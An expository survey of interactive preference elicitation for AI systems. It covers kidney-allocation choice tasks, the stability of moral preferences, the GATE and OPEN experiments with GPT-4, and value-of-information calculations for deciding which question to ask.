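# Interactive preference elicitation for AI systems in software, law and medicine

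## Preferences, choice tasks and their limits

Preference elicitation means asking people what they want and how they trade one good against another. Market researchers ask shoppers which of two phones they would buy, doctors ask patients what they hope to get from an operation, and lawyers ask clients what result they would accept. An AI system that acts for or advises someone needs to do the same. Many requests to such a system are underspecified, meaning they leave out something the right answer depends on. The system then has to guess, ask a question, or hand the decision to a qualified human.

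In interactive elicitation, the next question can depend on the answers so far. Much of the older evidence comes from a simpler method, in which people work through a prepared list of choices between two options and a statistical model infers their priorities from their answers. Researchers have repeatedly tested this method on the question of who should get a donor kidney.

### Facts, aims, trade-offs and authority

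The question "what do you want?" mixes four things that a system needs to distinguish. Facts describe the person's situation and are true regardless of how the person feels about them. Aims are the results the person wants. Trade-offs are how much of one aim the person would give up to get more of another. Authority covers who may decide and what the system may do without checking with the person again.

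| | Software | Law | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact | Which database the shop's website runs on | The date on which a tenant told the landlord about the damp | Which other drugs the patient takes |
| Aim | Customers can pay without opening an account | The tenant stays in the flat and the landlord repairs it | The patient is well enough to travel to a wedding in June |
| Trade-off | How much fraud the owner will put up with for a faster checkout | How much compensation the tenant would give up to avoid a hearing | How much nausea the patient would accept for a few more months of life |
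| Authority | Whether the coding assistant may change the live site | Whether the adviser may send the landlord an offer | Whether the patient consents, or who may consent for them |

Someone else can catch a mistake about a fact by checking a server log, a dated letter or a pharmacy record, but there is no such record of a trade-off, and the person may never have thought about it before being asked. A system could also get the facts, aims and trade-offs right and still have no authority to send the letter. Much of the experimental work on AI systems that ask questions concerns facts, so it is easy to mistake success at gathering facts for success at learning preferences.

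### Choice tasks and the model behind them

A choice task is a question that offers fixed options and records only which one the person picks. In kidney allocation tasks, researchers describe two fictional patients by a few features and ask which should receive the only available kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair in which Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependents, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours a week and is obese. Answers split 53% to 47%.

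The study's method, rather than its results, carries over to other domains. Its respondents judge between strangers, whereas a client or patient decides about their own life, and the researchers do not intend the results as guidance for real transplant policy.

The usual model behind such tasks is named after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. It assumes that each respondent attaches a weight to each feature, adds up the weighted features of each patient into a score, and tends to pick the patient with the higher score:

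$$\ln \frac{P(\text{picks A})}{P(\text{picks B})} = \sum_{F} \beta_F \,(A_F - B_F)$$

Here $A_F$ and $B_F$ are the two patients' values on feature $F$, and $\beta_F$ is the respondent's weight for it. Suppose a respondent has a weight of 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependent child. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, and patient B would gain 10 years and has one child. The right-hand side is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the odds of picking A are $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65 to 1, and the respondent picks A about 62% of the time. The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off, so this respondent counts one child as much as five years of life. In a real study, the researcher starts with the picks and looks for the weights that make them most probable.

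In this model, choices are partly random. If someone picks A with probability 0.62 and is asked the same question twice, their answers will differ 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38), assuming the answers are independent, even though their preferences haven't changed. If all of that person's weights were twice as large, the exchange rate between children and years would stay at five, but the probability of picking A would rise to 73%. Choices alone therefore can't show whether a respondent with small weights cares little about these features or cares a good deal but answers erratically.

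Pairwise comparison has several advantages. Boerstler and colleagues describe the format as intuitive, and it is also quick. In the larger of their two studies, the median answer to a repeated pair took six seconds. Everyone sees the same options, so a researcher can compare one person with another, or a person with a machine. The output is a set of numbers, which an allocation algorithm can use directly, unlike a transcript. Even a few choices evidently carry information about the individual. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) collected 40 kidney choices from each of 132 people. For each person, they fitted a small neural network to 20 of the choices and predicted the other 20 with 82% accuracy. Eight language models that received the same 20 choices as examples in their prompts reached only 51% to 64%.

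### Letting people flip a coin

A task with two options makes everyone state a preference, including people who would rather not. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of this in *Indecision Modeling*. They showed 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups recruited online. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient from each pair, while the 62 in the other could also answer that they would flip a coin.

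The group without the option of a coin flip cast 751 votes for the more popular patient in each pair and 149 for the other. In the group with that option, the counts were 581 and 74, and another 275 answers, about 30% of the total, were coin flips. On one question, the first group voted 54 to 6, while the second voted 22 to 5 with 35 coin flips.

When people had to choose between the two patients, they favored the more popular one by 5 to 1. In a group that could flip a coin instead, the majority was nearly 8 to 1 with the flips discarded and 3.4 to 1 with them split evenly between the patients. McElfresh and colleagues reject the hypotheses that discarding or splitting the flips recovers the forced result (p < 0.01). One of these methods could have worked if people flipped only when they had no preference. A calculation from the paper's counts suggests that, if the two groups were otherwise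 alike, about seven in ten of the answers that would have been flips went to the more popular patient when flipping wasn't allowed. So people who wanted to flip a coin did lean toward one patient, but they still preferred that the decision not rest on that leaning.

Suppose two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. According to McElfresh and colleagues, respondents overwhelmingly give the kidney to the lighter drinker if they have to choose, but most would flip a coin if that were allowed. A system that learned from the forced choices would count one extra drink a week against a patient in a life-or-death decision, and its training data would support doing so.

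Why people flip a coin is harder to establish. In a second study, with 40 random pairs per person, the same researchers fitted several models to each of the 106 respondents who flipped at least once. The best-fitting model for 29 of them was one in which people flip when the two patients are nearly equal, and for another 22 it was one in which people flip when both patients seem deserving. The standard model, which has no such account of indecision, fitted best for only 5. Each fit rests on 20 answers, so the classification of individuals is uncertain, but it seems safe to say that people flip for different reasons. They can also flip because they don't want to be the one who decides. McElfresh and colleagues point to work in moral psychology in which people did not want to "play god" and preferred that someone or something else take responsibility. If a task forces these people to choose,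 their refusal is recorded as a trade-off between the patients.

Dickerson and colleagues ran the coin experiment on language models and compared their answers with those people gave in the earlier research. Each model saw 14 pairs in the same order as the human respondents, with "Flip a coin" as a third option, and went through the series 60 times. The models rarely chose the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did, and four models never chose it when the researchers reran the test at a lower and a higher randomness setting. Rewording the third option ("Both patients are too similar", "I need more information") made little difference for most models. The models were also decisive in the two-option version, where 0.2% to 6% of their answers went against the majority choice, compared with 17% of human answers.

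Sixty runs of one model would be expected to vary less than 60 people. Dickerson and colleagues argue that the model's spread of answers is still the right one to compare, because a deployed system is one model that many people query. This seems right, though it doesn't fully answer the objection. The objection is weaker for the coin result, since a single person can flip coins too. A better reason for caution is that all the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The set-up also matters. When the researchers put each pair in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the coin for two pairs in which the patients differed only in drinking.

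Training on human answers helped somewhat. After the researchers trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions, the best, Qwen-3-14B, went from 45% to 66% accuracy at predicting answers when the coin was an option. The trained models began flipping coins, but over 60% of their flips came where the human respondent had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases in which the human had flipped. Many experiments on elicitation systems use a simulated user, a language model that answers the questions in place of a person. On this evidence, such a user may be much more decisive than the people it stands for.

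### The same patients on another day

Surveys of moral preference usually question each person once, but Boerstler and colleagues questioned the same people repeatedly. Respondents judged 60 pairs of kidney patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs recurred in every session, with the patients swapped left to right and their features reshuffled to prevent recognition. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. For each recurring pair, the researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they picked more often, so the lowest possible value is 50%.

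In the second study, stability was 99% or higher on three pairs chosen to be easy and 86% to 88% on three pairs chosen to divide people. Only 5 of the 52 respondents were perfectly stable throughout. Given the average stability and its spread between people, a person shown the same hard pair twice would give different answers about one time in five, which is a problem for a system that asks once and acts later.

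Respondents' answers wavered more when their fitted scores for the two patients were closer (a rank correlation of 0.54 on the hard pairs), which is roughly what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Carelessness does not explain this wavering well. Respondents had to confirm each pick, and they went back to change it in under 2% of trials. They also took longer over the answers that broke with their own pattern, for instance 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the pair described earlier. The amount of information on the screen does not explain it either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features and stability was still 99%.

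Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight features per patient and six recurring pairs that each appeared twice a session. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, they analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when more considerations conflicted. If the people who stayed were more conscientious than those who dropped out, the true rates are higher.

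Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person agreed over all possible pairs. In the second study, the average was 80% to 83%, depending on the type of model, against about 89% for an artificial respondent who followed a fixed rule without error. Either noise around a fixed set of weights or changes in the weights could explain that gap. In the larger study, however, agreement between two sessions' models fell as the time between the sessions grew, which steady noise would not produce. Growing fatigue might, and Keswani and colleagues do find that some respondents came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied at random.

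When a respondent's answers change from one day to the next, a system must decide which to follow. It should follow the later answer if she has thought harder and changed her mind, but the earlier one is better evidence if she was tired on the second day. Keswani and colleagues raise this question but do not claim to settle it, and they state that methods based on choices alone are poor at showing how and why a preference changed.

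Defenders of choice tasks can reasonably reply that respondents waver mostly on pairs they find nearly equal, where the wrong pick leads to little regret. Regret here means how much worse a decision is than the best one, given what the person in fact wants. On this view, the method is unreliable mainly where reliability matters least. That is true if the respondent has settled on the view that the patients have about the same claim, but not if the options seem close because of a conflict the respondent has not worked through, since further thought might then reveal a strong preference either way. The two cases can't be told apart from the fitted scores, which look the same in both.

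### Preferences that form in the answering

The discussion so far has assumed that people already have preferences, which the task measures with more or less error. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed evidence that preferences are often "constructed—not merely revealed" when someone asks for them, meaning that people form them while answering.

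The evidence comes mainly from preference reversals. In the classic case, people consider two bets of similar average value, one with a good chance of a modest win and one with a small chance of a large win. Many choose the bet with the likelier win, but many of the same people put a higher price on the other bet. Theories of rational choice rely on the principle that equivalent methods of asking, such as choosing and pricing, yield the same ranking. Psychologists call this procedure invariance. Given its failure, Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different methods produce different rankings.

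The kidney studies that repeat a question do not directly show that people construct their preferences when asked, because they use the same method on different days. The coin experiment comes closer, since changing the response format shifted the balance of votes between the same patients. But a fixed preference combined with a reluctance to decide could produce the same numbers. Many preferences are also firm before anyone asks, such as those for the easy pairs, which were 99% stable over two weeks.

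When people form a preference while answering questions, asking more questions of the same type will not uncover a truer one. The wording and order of the questions help shape the preference, so whoever designs them has some influence over the result. Designers therefore have more responsibility than if they were only measuring an existing preference, and that responsibility grows when a system can adapt each question to the last answer.

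### What a pick leaves out

Choice tasks are well suited to measuring trade-offs. The ratio of two features' weights is the rate at which a respondent would trade one for the other, and a researcher can estimate it with enough answers. The estimate is subject to the instability described above and assumes that the features' effects simply add up. That assumption can fail. For example, a respondent might count drinking against a patient only when it caused the kidney disease, and a model with one weight for drinking cannot represent that condition.

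A choice task can reveal a respondent's aims only if the designer included features that reflect them. A weight near zero suggests that the respondent does not care about a listed feature, but the weights cannot reflect a consideration that was never listed. Researchers know this, and some also interview their respondents. In the interview study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants worked through three pairwise comparisons about kidney allocation and discussed how they decided.

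The task supplies all the facts, and the respondent adds none. Each patient has a complete profile, so respondents cannot say that their answer depends on why patient B has waited so long. In software, law and medicine, a missing fact is often all that makes a decision hard.

An answer to a choice task also doesn't authorise anyone to act on it. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney rather than whom the respondent would give it to, so the answers were opinions about what should happen, not instructions to make it happen. Similarly, a tenant who says in a questionnaire that she would take £2,000 over a hearing has not told anyone to accept £2,000.

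Each answer in a choice task also conveys little information. The artificial respondent in the study by Boerstler and colleagues followed a simple ordered rule. It gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by who had more elderly dependents, and then compared years gained, obesity and working hours, in that order. Although it applied the rule perfectly, models fitted to different sessions of 60 answers disagreed with one another on about 11% of all possible pairs. A person who held that rule could have stated it in one sentence if the format had let them, which is much of the appeal of having a language model write open questions instead.

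## The GATE experiment: letting a language model ask the questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), a group from MIT and Stanford, tested whether a language model could find out what people want by interviewing them. Their paper, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, calls the method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model writes a question, the person answers in their own words, and the model reads the answer before writing the next question. When time runs out, a model reads the whole transcript and predicts what the person would decide in new cases. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It adds reruns on other models and describes the results somewhat differently.

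Nearly all the results come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. A newer model might write better questions, but it might also infer more from a short written description, so GATE's advantage could have grown or shrunk.

### Effort against agreement

Li and colleagues describe a person's preferences as a function $f$ that gives the person's decision in any case $x$. An elicitation policy, the rule or model that decides what to ask next, questions the person and produces a specification $s$, which in GATE is the transcript. A predictor $\hat f(s)$ reads the specification and makes its own decisions. The best policy is the one that minimises this quantity, averaged over people:

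$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \cdot C(s) + \beta \cdot A(f, \hat f(s))\right]$$

$C$ is the person's effort, for example the number of words they type. $A$ is the average disagreement between the predictor's decisions and the person's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights on $C$ and $A$. Suppose one policy makes people type 60 words and gets 20% of decisions wrong, while another takes 150 words and gets 15% wrong. If $\alpha$ is 0.001 per word and $\beta$ is 1, the short interview is better, with a total of 0.26 against 0.30. If $\beta$ is 3 instead, the long interview is better, with 0.60 against 0.66.

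Because the researchers gave everyone the same five minutes, they could compare how well the predictions agreed with people's decisions without optimising this formula or deciding how heavily to weigh effort. $A$ is an average, so every mistake counts equally. A lawyer who guesses 19 of a client's 20 wishes correctly has 95% agreement, even if the missed wish was to keep her home. Regret would be a better measure here, since losing her home would count for more than a minor mistake. $A$ could be defined using regret, since Li and colleagues say that its right definition depends on the domain.

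"Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models" sorts the ways of telling a machine what one wants along two axes. The first is whether the method is interactive or passive, where passive means the person supplies everything at once. The second is whether the person labels examples or writes freely.

| | Passive | Interactive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | Supervised learning: the person labels a set of cases | Active learning: an algorithm picks each case for the person to label from a fixed pool |
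| Free text | Prompting: the person writes a description | GATE: a model asks questions and the person answers in words |

The kidney surveys belong in the top left cell because respondents worked through prepared cases. Li and colleagues write that no existing machine learning method combined interaction with free text. Human interviewers have always worked that way, and in the 2023 version the researchers ask whether a language model could take their place.

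### What GPT-4 asked

The researchers tested three forms of GATE, which differ in the kind of question GPT-4 had to write:

- Generated examples, which the person accepts or rejects. GPT-4 might invent an article on fusion cuisine and ask whether the person would be interested in it.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health and wellness.
- Open-ended questions, such as what hobbies the person has and what draws them to those hobbies.

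People could answer any of these at whatever length they liked. GPT-4 received the topic and the transcript so far, with instructions to produce the question or example that would reveal the most beyond what earlier ones had covered. It had to judge this without the explicit calculation that some other methods use. Researchers have since trained models to choose questions. In an experiment on film tastes, the model in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) moved from broad questions about matters such as genre and decade to questions about details such as special effects.

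Li and colleagues had first let people converse freely with the model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent or got sidetracked by the latest answer. Setting the type of question in advance helped, though not with every model. Mixtral, an open model, kept asking one person about post-apocalyptic fiction for more than ten turns after they mentioned liking it. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral's next question was about articles on how running builds resilience, for instance in a post-apocalyptic scenario.

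The task closest to software was email validation, where GPT-4 had to learn which strings a person would accept as an email address. In the group that judged generated examples, one participant rejected `user.name+alias@example.co.uk` and accepted `user_name-123@example.org`. The rejection alone does not show whether the participant objected to the plus sign, the dot in the name or the `.co.uk` ending. The participant later accepted `user.name@123-example.com`, which at least rules out the dot.

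GPT-4 could ask about the plus sign directly with a yes-or-no question. It asked another participant whether to allow subdomains "and/or" special characters such as "+" or "_" in the username. A bare yes would have been hard to interpret because the question combined several, but the participant explained that subdomains and underscores were fine and plus signs were not. When asked about length, the same participant wanted to limit each part of the address to 128 characters. A third participant got an open-ended question about which special characters to allow and where, and answered only "A dot separating name". That participant may have wanted to ban underscores, or may not have thought of them.

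The technical standard for email allows plus signs, so someone who rejects them may be stating a preference or may be wrong about a fact. The 2023 version of the paper presents email validation as a way to gather requirements for software, while the 2025 version presents it as a way to find out how much people know about a subject, for example before teaching them. The later description fits the instructions better, because they asked participants for their intuition about what an email address could look like and told them not to work out the rules for a good one. The email results are therefore mainly evidence about learning people's beliefs.

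### The test

The study had 388 participants. The researchers recruited them on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and, for the email task, also from computer science programs at US universities. Each participant used one method in one domain. Besides email validation, the domains were content recommendation (which articles would you read?) and moral reasoning (when is it ethical to steal a loaf of bread?). The researchers aimed for 20 to 30 people in each group, but in the email task the three groups that answered GPT-4's questions had only 19 or 20 each.

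For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences, which served as a prompt for GPT-4. In content recommendation, two further groups spent five minutes labelling real news articles. One group's articles were chosen at random, and the other's by an algorithm that varied the topics.

Each participant then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each. Its score on a case was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it put 0.8 on yes, it scored 0.8 for a yes and 0.2 for a no. People disagreed enough for the test to show whether GPT-4 had learned about individuals. Their answers had an average entropy of 0.77 bits per question, where 0 would mean that everyone agreed and 1 would mean an even split.

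The main measure also rewards speed. Li and colleagues measured how far the score rose above that of GPT-4's guesses before any interaction, plotted this gain against time in minutes, and took the area under the curve. A method that gains 0.10 during the first minute and nothing afterwards has an area of 0.45, while one that climbs steadily to 0.10 over the five minutes has an area of 0.25, although both end at the same score. The researchers left out the time GPT-4 took to produce its questions, so slow generation did not reduce the area.

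### Results

According to the 2023 version, GATE did better than user-written prompts in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the time-weighted score. Three kinds of question in three domains make nine settings, and it is not clear what the tenth was. The 2025 version drops both counts. Its results on the time-weighted score, by domain, are as follows:

| Domain | Test cases | People per group | GATE against no interaction | Open-ended questions against the other approaches |
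| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content recommendation | 16 articles | 30–31 | All three kinds of question significantly better | Significantly better than written prompts and labelled articles |
| Moral reasoning | 28 scenarios | 30–31 | All three significantly better | No significant difference from written prompts |
| Email validation | 54 addresses | 19–26 | Only generated examples significantly better | Significantly better than written prompts |

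The email result is weaker evidence for GATE than it looks, because people's written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. Open-ended questions could therefore beat the descriptions without doing significantly better than no interaction. The best support for GATE comes from content recommendation, where open-ended questions beat every alternative, and still did when a later model, GPT-4o, made the predictions from the same transcripts.

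GATE's advantage is less clear on other measures. Its score after five minutes was still generally better, but often not significantly. Li and colleagues conclude that GATE improves the predictions quickly and then stagnates, at which point further questions may not be worth the trouble. The gains were also smaller and more variable on a measure of how well GPT-4's probabilities separated the cases people accepted from those they rejected.

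In the email task, the predictions were worse with GPT-4o than with GPT-4. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being more sensitive to noisy answers. In their example, a participant said no when asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, but later accepted `user@domain.edu`, which GPT-4o had predicted they would reject. But the participant may have meant that a period is not required. If so, the answer was consistent with accepting the address, and GPT-4o had misread "not required" as "not allowed". A follow-up question such as "So you'd reject an address with a period there?" would have clarified what the participant meant.

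Participants generally found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and less demanding when they only had to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions. People who wrote descriptions overestimated how much they had covered. In content recommendation, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. In moral reasoning, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

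### The participant who left out .edu

One participant who wrote a description for the email task said that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk", but later accepted `user@domain.edu`. A programmer who followed the written rule would have built a sign-up form that rejected students with American university addresses, which would have surprised the participant who wrote the rule.

Li and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch in several participants, and suggest that people may lack a clear and complete understanding of their own preferences, especially in technical domains. A simple explanation is that recognising something is easier than recalling it, so the participant was happy with .edu all along but did not think of it while writing. *DimSteer* (2026), a tool for adjusting the style of text that a language model writes, applies the same principle by showing writers the ways a text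 could vary instead of waiting for an instruction. It's also possible that the participant had no view about .edu until the address appeared on the screen, which would make this a constructed preference.

Under either explanation, it makes sense to test a general rule on concrete cases before acting on it. The benefit of such testing may explain why generated examples were the only type of question that did significantly better than no interaction in the email task, but with 20 people in that group, this is only a guess. An open-ended question about permitted endings could easily have drawn the same incomplete answer as the written prompt.

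### Checking for changed preferences

If GPT-4's questions had changed what people wanted, a high score could mean that the model had made people more predictable instead of learning what they already preferred. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared people who had answered GPT-4's questions with people who had only written a description. For each test case, they plotted the share of yes answers in one group against the share in the other. The points lie close to the line of equal shares, and the researchers report no sign that the interaction had shifted people's preferences.

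This rules out a large push in one direction across many cases, but smaller effects could have escaped notice. In moral reasoning, 30 people wrote descriptions and 91 answered questions, so chance would often produce a gap of 10 percentage points on a scenario that divides people evenly. The comparison also uses group averages, which could stay the same if the questions made some people stricter about theft and others more lenient.

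All participants spent time on the subject before judging the test cases. Writing about their views for up to five minutes could also have shaped those views, and the comparison can't detect a change caused by both writing and answering the model's questions. Li and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't establish that a model's questions generally leave preferences unchanged, and other experiments have found that questions can steer people.

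### Replacing the participants with a model

Li and colleagues also repeated the interviews with simulated users. They gave a language model a short description of a person and had it answer up to five questions in that role. For article recommendations, the description was a brief biography, for example of a junior surgeon who runs marathons. For moral reasoning, it was an ethical theory ("You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics"), and for email validation, an exact pattern that addresses had to match.

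The researchers then checked whether the elicitation methods that worked well on simulated users also worked well on people. They generally did in content recommendation and email validation, but in moral reasoning the simulated results did not predict the human ones. The researchers suspect that a single description cannot capture the subtleties of human moral reasoning. For example, neither "Kantian" nor "utilitarian" describes well a person who thinks theft is wrong but would forgive a hungry parent. The study compared at most four methods in the moral and email domains, so the results in those domains are not strong evidence of whether simulations predict human results.

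The success in email validation is also less reassuring than it seems, because a simulated user with an exact pattern has a complete rule before the first question. Such tests can show whether a model extracts a fully formed preference, but much of the difficulty with real people is helping them remember or work out what they want, as with the participant who left out .edu. Simulated users remain common because they are cheap and quick to question. *TO-GATE* (2025), which trains a model to ask better questions, uses language models as the users and concedes that real elicitation "could be slightly different from the simulations". The moral reasoning result suggests that the difference is more than slight for decisions that depend on values.

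### Why software, law and medicine are harder

In both versions of the GATE paper, Li and colleagues describe software design and legal and medical decision-making as harder than the tasks they tested because these fields have "a richer set of constraints and edge cases", but don't elaborate. Constraints matter because they force people to give things up. A tenant who would like full compensation and no hearing, for example, may find that she can't have both. In the experiment, each decision was independent of the others. A participant could say yes to all 16 articles, so the test revealed little about trade-offs between competing aims.

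Participants also had all the information they needed, since the questions concerned their own tastes and intuitions. But a client in a legal case often doesn't know which facts matter, and a patient can't say how much nausea a treatment is worth without knowing how likely nausea is. Both need to ask questions too. The GATE instructions told participants to avoid follow-up questions because the chatbot couldn't respond to them.

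Each interview ended when time ran out, so the study could not test whether GPT-4 could identify when it had asked enough questions. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a more recent method called CLIPR, in which the model decides within a fixed limit whether it has enough information and then writes the person's preferences as a numbered list of rules. This list is easier to check than a transcript. But the decision to stop still depends on the model's judgment, and missing a question about a patient's allergies would do more harm than missing one about cold drinks, which CLIPR asks about in a published extract.

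A single five-minute session can't show whether someone would give the same answers a week later, and the repeated kidney surveys suggest that on hard questions many people would not. How people want to be asked can also change. In the first study of *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), participants began to develop preferences about this as they gained experience. The researchers then followed three of them over at least six longer sessions each.

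The participants' answers had no consequences for them. They earned about a dollar for five minutes at the study's average rate, and nobody used the transcripts to build a website, send a letter or change a prescription. The study therefore could not show how carefully people would check a decision made on their behalf. Li and colleagues warned that interaction might lead people to trust a model's output too much, and left the matter to later research. Their worry now looks justified. In an experiment with 180 people, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) found that those who had answered clarifying questions spent less time checking the assistant's recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones.

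## Choosing the next question by calculation

In the GATE experiment, GPT-4 used its own judgment to decide which question would reveal the most. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) replaces that judgment with a calculation. In its method, OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), a statistical model tracks the person's likely preferences and picks each question, and a separate language model words it.

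### How OPEN picks a question

OPEN first has GPT-4 list the features that might matter to people in a given domain. In the experiment, people chose between news articles, and GPT-4 listed ten topics, such as politics, health and cooking, in order of likely interest.

OPEN describes a person by ten weights, one per topic, and uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as the kidney studies to predict choices from them. The weights are unknown at the start, so OPEN gives each one a bell-shaped probability distribution centered on zero, which favors neither liking nor disliking. The distributions are widest for the topics at the top of GPT-4's list, because Handa and colleagues assume people differ most over the topics that matter most. Exact calculation with these distributions is intractable, so OPEN uses a sample of imaginary people, or "personas", each with their own ten weights.

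Each question compares two kinds of article, and each kind combines two topics. Ten topics make 45 combinations and therefore 990 possible comparisons. OPEN estimates how much the answer to each comparison would reduce its uncertainty about the weights, and picks the comparison with the largest expected reduction. A comparison scores well if the personas have clear but conflicting preferences about it. If they would all pick the same article, the answer is predictable and OPEN learns little from it. OPEN also learns little if no persona has a clear preference, because the answer is then mostly chance.

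GPT-4 then puts the selected comparison into plain language and invents an example article for each side. The person picks one, and OPEN gives more weight to the personas that would probably have made the same pick. Suppose two personas are equally probable, and one would pick the first article with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.27. If the person picks the first article, the first persona becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the second. OPEN draws a new sample of personas that reflects these weights and chooses the next comparison.

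OPEN predicts a choice between two real articles by having GPT-4 rate how strongly each article features each topic, then applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the ratings.

### The user study

Handa and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through Prolific. Each participant answered questions for five minutes and then chose between the articles in 15 pairs, made from 30 *New York Times* articles on subjects from weekly recipes to the fighting in Myanmar. The six conditions varied who chose the questions and who made the predictions:

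| Questions | Predictions | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPEN's comparisons | OPEN | 44 |
| GPT-4's own comparisons | OPEN | 48 |
| OPEN's comparisons, shown as raw feature values | OPEN | 39 |
| OPEN's comparisons | GPT-4 | 44 |
| GPT-4's own comparisons | GPT-4 | 41 |
| GPT-4's open-ended questions | GPT-4 | 39 |

Each method's score was its gain in accuracy over the five minutes, measured as an area under a curve, much as in GATE. The paper shows the scores in a bar chart, where the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

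OPEN did best when it both chose the questions and made the predictions. Its predictions were worse when GPT-4 chose the comparisons, even though GPT-4 had the same list of topics. This is the most direct evidence that choosing questions by calculation helps. Plain language also helped, since predictions were much worse when participants had to interpret the feature values themselves. One participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

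It is less clear that calculated comparisons are better than open-ended questions. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons chosen by either OPEN or GPT-4. The full OPEN system still performed best because its statistical model made better use of the answers than GPT-4 did. That model could not process free text, so the study could not test it with open-ended questions.

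The researchers also asked participants to rank the ten topics by importance. These rankings predicted participants' choices less accurately than OPEN's learned weights did. A ranking can put science above sport without showing by how much, and a choice between articles that mix several topics can depend on the size of that difference. OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced its weights to a ranking, so the lower accuracy of participants' rankings doesn't necessarily mean that people misjudge what they like.

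### Information gain and the value of a question

The quantity OPEN maximizes is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty from asking a question. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is one bit when two possibilities are equally likely and zero when the answer is certain. If $\theta$ is what the system wants to learn and $y$ is the answer to question $q$, the information gain is

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(\theta) - \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, H(\theta \mid q, y)$$

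where $H$ is the entropy. The same formula works outside preference elicitation. A coding assistant, for example, can use it to choose test inputs that separate candidate programs.

Information gain ignores what the system will do with the answer. The value of a question is the expected improvement in the final decision, before the cost of asking is subtracted. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this standard formula from decision theory:

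$$\mathrm{Value}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid q, y] \; - \; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Here $U(a)$ is how good action $a$ is for the person. The first term is the expected result of choosing the best action after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected result of choosing now.

Suppose a client has to choose between going to trial and accepting a settlement. She wants either vindication or certainty, and her adviser thinks each is equally likely. The options are worth the following to her, on a scale from 0 to 1 that already allows for the risk of losing:

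| | If she wants vindication | If she wants certainty | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Settlement | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

Without asking a question, the adviser can achieve an average of at most 0.65. If the client's answer is always right, the adviser picks trial for a client who wants vindication and settlement for one who wants certainty, and the average rises to (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.80.

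Now suppose her answer is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because she has not thought about it much. If she says vindication, trial is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 and settlement only 0.62. If she says certainty, settlement is worth 0.68 and trial 0.50. The two answers are equally likely, so choosing the better option after each answer is worth 0.74 on average.

| Question | Information gain | Expected result | Value of the question |
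| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 bits | 0.65 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Always right | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The less reliable answer carries about a quarter of the information but 60% of the value. The two measures can also come apart completely. Suppose new evidence weakens the case, so that a trial is worth only 0.5 even to a client who wants vindication. Settlement is now better whatever she wants. Asking her still yields a full bit if her answer is certain to be right, but the question is worth nothing because no answer would change the decision. (She might still value being asked, which the formula leaves out unless someone adds it to $U$.)

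The value of a question also depends on what would happen without it. *CLEAT* (2026), which describes a way to train systems to ask for clarification, compares asking now with letting the system carry on, including any questions it would ask later. If the adviser would ask about vindication at the next meeting anyway, a reminder to ask today adds little.

### When to stop

Dong and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty from the value of each question and stop asking when no question has a positive net value. In the settlement example, the 80% question would be worth asking with a penalty of 0.02 but not with a penalty of 0.10.

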